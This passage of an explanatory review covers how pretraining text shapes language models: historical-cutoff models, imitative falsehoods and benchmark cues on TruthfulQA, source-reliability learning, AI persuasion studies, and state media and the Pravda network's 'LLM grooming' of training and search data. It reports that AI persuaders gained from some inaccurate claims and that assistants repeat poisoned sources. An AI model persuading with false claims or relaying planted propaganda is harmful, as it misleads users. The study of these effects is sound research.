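| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Qwen's lead over TypewriterLM fell from 30 points to 14 after the rewriting. A modern AI model rewrote the items, and only some of them, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. A change in difficulty alone does not easily explain why the scores of old and modern models moved in opposite directions.

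Post-training brings in another modern influence. Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to converse. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. Talkie became better at following instructions, but an earlier version began to answer in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. This influence affects only the chat version, not the pretrained model that the team compared with its twin.

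For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues more strictly required every word in their example answers to occur in a passage from before 1914, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". GPT-1900, by comparison, had learned from modern AI answers written without this restriction. When GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the two models' answers, it preferred TypewriterLM's in up to 46.5% of comparisons. The restriction therefore seems to have done little harm to the answers, though TypewriterLM's size may have helped, since it is more than twice as large as GPT-1900. Some modern influence remained, because Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers.

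### Do these models reproduce old attitudes?

Models learn expectations and prejudices from old text, along with facts. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, talkie answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer also included a warning that animosities in Europe might still start one. Its description of 2026 included steamships that linked London and New York in ten days.

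*Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, calls talkie exclusionary, racist and sexist. It reports that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in the model. Levine and colleagues themselves warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend users.

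Such answers are a poor guide to what most people believed in 1930, because publishers and libraries decided whose writing survived. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and Luo and colleagues describe the result as only one possible worldview of 1913. The corpus also mixes periods, and most of its text dates from the 19th century. The 1913 cutoff is therefore the latest date the model can reflect, but much of its output may reflect language and ideas a century older. When asked what "train" means, the model described cars drawn by a locomotive, but it defined "matches" as the act of matching and did not mention the kind that light fires.

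There is much less evidence about attitudes than about facts. Most of it is individual answers, many from a chat model whose training involved modern AI. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues compared old and modern models on a fixed set of questions about values. Luo and colleagues also point out that leaks of later text are harder to detect in attitudes than in facts. A mention of the United Nations clearly comes from after 1930, but a tolerant opinion could come from a minority of writers at the time.

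### Newer historical models

The talkie team has released the pretrained model, the chat version and the modern twin, which the talkie-lm page on Hugging Face offers for controlled comparisons. The team planned a larger model for the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest of its kind. That paper proposes using historical models to study how people think today, and includes a small trial. Hobbyists can build much smaller models. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building one with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80.

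Other projects vary the cutoff date of the training text. *SciTBERT* (2026) trained 13 models for scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each using only documents produced by the end of that year. Researchers can compare models from consecutive years to see what another year of text adds. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach from English to Classical Chinese with a model built to study knowledge cutoffs.

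## What does a model learn from text written to mislead, persuade or entertain?

The same claim can be written for different purposes, and a page's date doesn't show which one its author had. The sentence "this pill cures colds in a day" could come from a mistaken blogger, a swindler, a satirical newspaper, a character in a novel or an advertisement. People who make honest mistakes believe what they write, while liars don't but want readers to. Satirists and novelists don't believe such claims either, but expect readers to know that. Advertisers and advocates want readers to buy something or take a side, and they can persuade them without saying anything false, by leaving out whatever doesn't help their case.

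Real claims often fall between these types. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers rated 60% of them false and 8% true. The remaining 32% fitted neither label, and included satire, outdated truths, mixtures of true and false statements, and claims that mislead without lying.

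### Why does training reward falsehoods?

The pretraining loss does not take account of an author's purpose or of whether the text is true. Suppose a corpus contains many passages about smashing a mirror, and 70% continue with seven years of bad luck and 30% with broken glass. A model that gives the two continuations those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives broken glass 99% has an average loss of about 4.7 bits, because it gives only 1% to the more common continuation. Training therefore pushes the model towards the superstition, whether the 70% came from believers, novelists or comedians, unless the earlier text helps the model tell these sources apart.

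Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the model's training data. They distinguish it from an ordinary mistake, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that predicts its training data better should make fewer ordinary mistakes but repeat more of the misconceptions in that data.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat human falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, and that a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire is to invite them in and stake them. *DISCO* (2025) gives an example from advertising, in which models asked which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get often answer "Gillette", probably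 because of the brand's slogans.

The best model in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a human participant answered 94% truthfully. Answers such as "no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse. Asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

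Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the test might have exploited some other weakness of large models. But larger models did better on questions of the same form that involved no misconception, which supports the explanation that they had learned the misconceptions from their training data.

### Do current models still repeat misconceptions?

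The decline with size did not last. Bashlovkina and colleagues found that agreement with fact-checkers, on a measure where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.51 in the smallest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 to 0.80 in the largest. In 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that larger models now tend to do better even before post-training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Pretrained models still scored well below finished assistants with similar general abilities, so post-training seems to account for much of the improvement.

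However, high scores on this test are weak evidence of truthfulness. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer corpora may contain them. The answer options can also reveal which one is correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer.

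In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found a similar flaw in the pairs. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer's wording, including its length and its number of negations and hedges. Without seeing any questions, the classifier identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation helped most, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of the original 790 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Namjoo and colleagues say current models are approaching the human baseline on the full set of pairs, but those scores could partly reflect the same cues.

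Results also depend on the subject. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extended the test beyond English, found that models handled universal facts better across languages than facts that depend on place or time.

### Can a model recognise an unreliable speaker?

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model can learn to distinguish reliable kinds of author from unreliable ones. Reliable authors who write about different subjects may share a formal style and agree on many facts, while unreliable authors may share other features. The model could group each kind into a persona, infer from the context which persona a text fits, and apply that judgement to subjects on which it has never read that author. In the latent-source formula, it would infer a kind of author as well as a particular one. If the model simply repeated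 the most common answer instead, developers would have to correct its misconceptions one at a time.

The team asked Alpaca, a small assistant built on a Meta model, the TruthfulQA questions and trained a probe on the model's internal activity recorded before it began to answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be true with an F1 score of about 65%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It did better than guessing overall and in five of the six largest question categories. Since there was no answer yet, the probe must have picked up on something in the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption.

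Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on either true answers or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality does not teach a model that one cold day is weak evidence about the climate. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column gives results for a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions.

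| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, marked by a model | TruthfulQA, marked by people | Other misconceptions, marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Training on trivia questions did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain. But the team acknowledges that learning that "no" is often the right answer could explain part of it. On the separate set, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, within the margin of error, although training on false answers clearly lowered it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) is more sceptical about the internal evidence and concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

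### What kind of corpus produces such a persona?

Joshi and colleagues answered this by training small transformers on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. Every equation began with a symbol that identified the speaker.

In one corpus, speakers A and B used the true meaning of all four operators at least 80% of the time, and speaker C at most 20% of the time. In the other, each of these three speakers was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap. Both corpora also included four more speakers, who used only three of the operators. The team then tested how the model would continue these four speakers' equations with the fourth operator.

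With the first corpus, the model gave true answers for a speaker who had been reliable on the other three operators and false answers for one who had been unreliable. With the second corpus, its answers showed no clear pattern. They were false even for the most reliable new speaker, because the most similar original speaker was wrong about the fourth operator. Both corpora contained correct equations for every operator, so the first result depended on the same speakers being right about many things.

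Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, far more accurately than the answer to an unrelated calculation. The model had apparently computed both answers and then produced the one that fit the speaker. If large models do the same, that would explain why a few examples can change their truthfulness so much. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%.

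A real author may be reliable about medicine but wrong about history, and web text has no symbol that identifies the author. A persona can therefore help only if unreliable authors write in a recognisably different way.

### Do models learn more from sources that have been right before?

A model might also learn more from a source that has proved reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by giving famous people random aliases. Each short definition began with one of two random strings used as tags, then linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra.

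The team fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on these definitions, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. In a second stage, the model was trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions or answers. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but made more use of the ones with that tag.

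The effect was small but statistically significant, and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, definitions with a new tag worked even better than those with the reliable tag. The team could not explain this, but it suggests that the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favor the reliable one.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a much larger effect in a simpler test. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, attributed to two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's version. They then asked the model about the other 20.

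| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model only had to recall a description. When the team also asked it to act like the chatbot, early results were inconclusive. Both experiments used fine-tuning on small, artificial datasets with a label in front of every statement. A website's reliability is rarely so consistent, so learning which sources are reliable from an unlabelled web corpus would be much harder.

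### Do assistants discount poor sources when they read them?

Assistants now search the web, so they need to judge sources while answering as well as during training. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. The advice apparently came from jokes on Reddit and articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured this weakness with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. An AI model wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each came with a matching web address. In one example, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls $9.5 billion. The assistants were told to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often they failed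 when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction.

| Model | Answered from the story when it was the only source | Failed to give Britannica's answer when the two conflicted | Used the story in a factual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the story, so it could tell them apart. But when the story was the only source, it almost never gave the correct response, "I don't know". When asked, all the models could identify the better sources. While planning one summary, Gemini noted that fan fiction is creative writing, but it still included a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

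Models did worse with real news articles than with the artificial documents, whose styles differ more. When an article from Reuters conflicted with one from an unreliable site, Gemini failed to give Reuters' version 24.0% of the time, compared with an average of 9.3% for the artificial documents. The models may therefore have relied heavily on style to recognise poor sources.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues reported even weaker results for news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named site gave a certain figure, which was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, according to a composite of existing ratings.

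Models showed little sign of trusting reliable sites more, since they changed their answers only slightly more when the figure came from one. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. In matched pairs, the more reliable site had the larger effect 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

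The models were somewhat better at judging the figures themselves. The correlation between the size of the change and how much closer the new figure was to the truth ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. GPT-5 kept 92% of its initially correct answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. Larger and newer models generally did better on these measures, but not at using source reliability.

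When the models were asked to rate each site before answering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite, so the ratings were fairly informative. The size of their changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with the composite. The models therefore misjudged some sites and also applied their own ratings inconsistently.

Both studies weaken the idea that pretraining alone teaches a model to discount unreliable speakers. They do not refute the fine-tuning experiments, which tested what a model learns during training, not how it treats a document in its prompt. The newest model in either study was GPT-5, which is no longer current, so the exact failure rates may be out of date.

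### How persuasive are AI models?

Text written to persuade might also teach a model how to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

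| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who practised against the AI and studied its replies still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and a conversation with AI by 21.3 pence.

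Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of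 lying when more of the claims were inaccurate.

According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and prompts also produced less accurate claims. In the 2026 paper's experiment, 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold. The experiment tested only one model, but it shows that a chatbot can persuade people with mostly accurate information.

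### Where does persuasive skill come from?

A persuasive assistant draws on facts, most of which it presumably learned in pretraining, and on conversational habits from post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models in the prompt to persuade by providing information. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, so the models' advantage does not look like it comes from imitating advertising copy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the earlier study found factual richness mattered more for persuasion than model size or tailoring messages to the individual.

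These findings help explain what makes a conversation persuasive, but not which stage of training taught the model to persuade. The 2026 experiments compared finished assistants that differed in both training corpora and post-training. A direct test would be to train matched models on corpora with and without advertising and advocacy, give them the same post-training, and measure how much they persuade people. The corpora would need to contain the same facts. Otherwise, the model trained without advocacy might be less persuasive simply because its training data contained less information about policy.

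In the fine-tuning experiment by Joshi and colleagues, training Alpaca on false answers made it give false answers to unrelated questions. The model had probably already learned many of these misconceptions in pretraining, and fine-tuning made it repeat them more often. To deceive someone, though, a speaker has to keep track of what is true and what the listener believes, and the experiment did not test where a model learns to do that.

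## Can governments change what models say through what they publish?

A government that scripts newspaper articles usually wants to influence its own citizens, but web crawlers also collect those articles and pages that copy from them. A model trained on these pages learns to predict the government's wording. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this process in China, from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. The researchers studied state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. They report six studies and acknowledge that none is decisive alone.

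### How much official text does a Chinese corpus contain?

The team compared two collections of articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

The comparison counted the five-word sequences that two documents shared. If each document contains 500 different sequences and they have 100 in common, their similarity is 100/√(500 × 500) = 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied from the other or both had copied from a common source. The other assistant judged that 95% had.

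About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents, although the team's list of sites was probably incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches included a site for reading novels and the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with an official article. Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from standard official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet, rather than from reprinted articles.

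They also report that CulturaX contains 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but they counted the matching documents by wording and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was about 12.

### Does official text change a model's answers?

Commercial developers might have removed such text before training. To check, the team chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. The models came close to the real ending for 3% to almost 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as often as for the others.

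The models had very probably seen the official phrases in training, though the test does not show on which pages. A model might guess the end of a slogan it had never read, but the official phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, only 6% of the official phrases' openings always led to the same ending, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases.

To measure the effect of such text, the team continued pretraining copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar subjects, dates and lengths. They trained a third on other Chinese pages from CulturaX. All three then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more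 favourable to China than one from a model without the extra Chinese text, so a rate of 50% would mean no change.

After 6,400 scripted articles, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the first copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. After 64,000 scripted articles, the first copy answered that China is a democratic country.

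The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was also strong in Japanese, which shares many tokens with Chinese, but weaker in English. This fits the earlier evidence that shared tokens help a model apply what it learns in one language to another.

The other two kinds of Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, though by less. Scripted articles therefore had an effect of their own, but part of the change came from Chinese writing in general. That part could reflect the sincere views of Chinese authors or censorship, which also removes criticism from ordinary pages, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

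The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The model also saw the articles at the very end of pretraining, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution because recently added documents influence a model more. Commercial developers mix such text with trillions of other tokens. Post-training in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect, so later training can partly undo it. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

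### Do commercial models answer differently in Chinese and English?

If commercial models have learned from official text, they should be more favourable to China's government when people ask in Chinese. The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt it came from. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

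When AI judges assessed answers to a larger set of questions about China, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also answered more favorably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States in either language. The pattern held for 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

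A model's answers can differ between languages for other reasons. Chinese authors may simply think better of their country than foreigners do. Developers also do much of their post-training in English, so a model may learn a balanced tone in English and partly lose it in Chinese. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four leading models, discusses a conflict between biased data and developers' guardrails. It found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

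A developer's choices can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. That gap reflects differences in corpus, post-training and regulation, so it does not isolate the effect of state media.

### Does the pattern hold outside China?

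The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The team asked the same four models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

The less free a country's press, the more often models gave the more favourable answer in that country's own language. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were similar to those in English or slightly less favourable. With one exception, the pattern also held for every model when the team used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead of English.

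This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. They tend to be poorer and have less text online, and a model that is weak in Turkmen might give blander, politer answers in it. The team tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern did not appear, so general politeness is an unlikely explanation. Patriotism among ordinary authors is harder to rule out. The study also cannot separate the effects of what governments publish from the effects of what they suppress, because less criticism could produce the same result as more praise.

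Other official publishers may have a similar influence. A smaller study of vaccination schedules suggested that health authorities also affect models' answers, particularly in languages spoken mainly in one country.

### Do newer models show the same effect?

The main audits ran between November 2023 and February 2025 on models that developers have since retired, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones. Messing, a team member, reports that across countries the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, gives results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

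The original study counted refusals as answers, and they usually lost the comparison, while the new study leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in *Model Audit*. In *Cross-National Audit*, which covers the 37 countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, the results for Gemini and DeepSeek are based on a less sensitive set of questions than those for GPT-5.5.

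The difference between a model's answers in two languages can also understate its bias. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, a smaller gap than in the older models, because its English answers were already very favourable. In direct comparisons, it was the most pro-China of the models in both languages.

Newer models also completed far more of the official phrases. *Memorization Evidence* explains that these models were told to continue the text without comment and were allowed four times as much output as the older ones. Some of the increase may come from this new procedure, although larger models generally do memorise more.

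### What happens when independent publishers block crawlers?

Governments influence a corpus through what they publish and by keeping it free to read while other publishers withdraw theirs. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured this with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb2. The paper defines state media as outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which is broader than the definition Waight and colleagues use. The team used an existing database, State Media Monitor, to divide these outlets into those whose content the state controls and those that are editorially independent, such as the BBC.

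State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. Their share is much larger in some smaller languages, where there is little other text.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
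| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets supply about a tenth of Uyghur pages. The label does not show which government controls them, and several states may publish in the same language. In Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, public broadcasters supply a similar share of the text, but the state does not control its content.

State media supply only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if most official wording reaches a corpus through other sites.

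Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, in two jumps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while controlled pages declined far less. The team attributes the second jump to publishers blocking crawlers, but it inferred this from the page counts, and changes in how Common Crawl selects pages could also have contributed.

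The main change between 2013 and 2025 was the loss of independent reporting. The independent outlets' share of all English pages fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%, while the controlled outlets' share rose only slightly, from about 0.14% (39% of 0.36%) to about 0.18% (93% of 0.19%).

These figures apply the database's 2025 labels to every earlier year, although government control of an outlet can change. The largest such case is the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. The database moved it from independent to controlled in 2025, and it accounts for much of the American material, the largest national group in English. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the relabelling did not cause the trend, but the exact size of the increase depends on which labels are used.

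Private newspapers, which the dataset does not cover, also have reasons to withdraw. Waight and colleagues note that many have lost income and now charge readers, and that the *New York Times* is suing to stop AI companies from using its articles. State outlets depend less on sales and are often free. A publisher that opts out keeps control of its work but leaves a larger share of the freely available news to outlets that want the widest possible audience.

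Blocking a crawler prevents only new visits, so older crawls still contain earlier articles. The loss of news coverage should therefore be greatest for recent events, on which models already tend to be weak. A developer could recover some of that coverage by paying for access to news archives, but counts based on public crawls would not show this.

A large imbalance already exists on some subjects. In one sample from WorldStateMedia, state-controlled Russian outlets had published 215,984 articles in English and Ukrainian ones 4,066. On most topics related to Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the factual statements the team extracted. They described the peninsula as having "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. The sample leaves out other English-language reporting on Crimea, which would reduce the imbalance in a full corpus.

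### Do propaganda networks aim at AI systems?

The official Chinese articles were meant for human readers, and the researchers writing in *Nature* have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, may be different. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, according to Bergmanis and colleagues, who filtered it out of their own corpus. It published over 3.6 million articles that year, and investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood the training data of AI models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

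Pages that governments publish can affect a model's answers in two ways. They can enter a training corpus and change the model's parameters, which takes months and affects only models trained afterwards. Or an assistant with live search can read a page while answering, possibly on the day it appears. In the second case, the model's parameters don't change, and the developer can stop the effect by removing the site from the search results.

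Most of the evidence on Russian propaganda concerns finished assistants, and results vary widely depending on the questions asked. Bergmanis and colleagues cite an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos, which collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

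GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search may return little besides sites aligned with the Kremlin. Both repeated contested or false claims from such sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The test shows how assistants behave in the worst case and doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet propaganda.

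In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue that earlier audits exaggerated how much chatbots spread propaganda, mainly because the audits asked too few questions. Their own study generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even on questions drawn from the propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with its narratives, and the rate was lower on ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. They sometimes cited the Pravda network, but cited reliable news sources far more often.

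Language has a stronger effect on which sources assistants with live search cite. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. For Sweden's election, they cited such sources in 20.9% of answers in Russian.

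The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations did not increase as the Latvian election approached, so the team attributes them mainly to how assistants choose sources in Russian rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely included a note that a source belonged to a state. Earlier experiments showed that assistants are also poor at giving less weight to unreliable sites.

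*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* directly tested the effect of retrieved articles. Four older models were asked, in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and were given articles from the claimants' state media. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. English articles written for foreigners increased the differences between answers in different languages more than articles for domestic readers did. When the articles came from all the claimants, the answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

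None of these results shows what the Pravda network has achieved through training. Researchers could find out by testing models with live search switched off, or by training matched models with and without the network's pages. Any general effect would probably be small. Even if all 3.6 million articles had been in English and had passed filtering, they would have made up about one in 2,700 of the web documents left in Olmo 3's corpus after cleaning. But a source's share of the documents on a particular subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus, as the Chinese results show. If the network invents a story that no one else covers, a model might learn about it only from the network's pages.

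## How does the mixture shape the character of a finished assistant?

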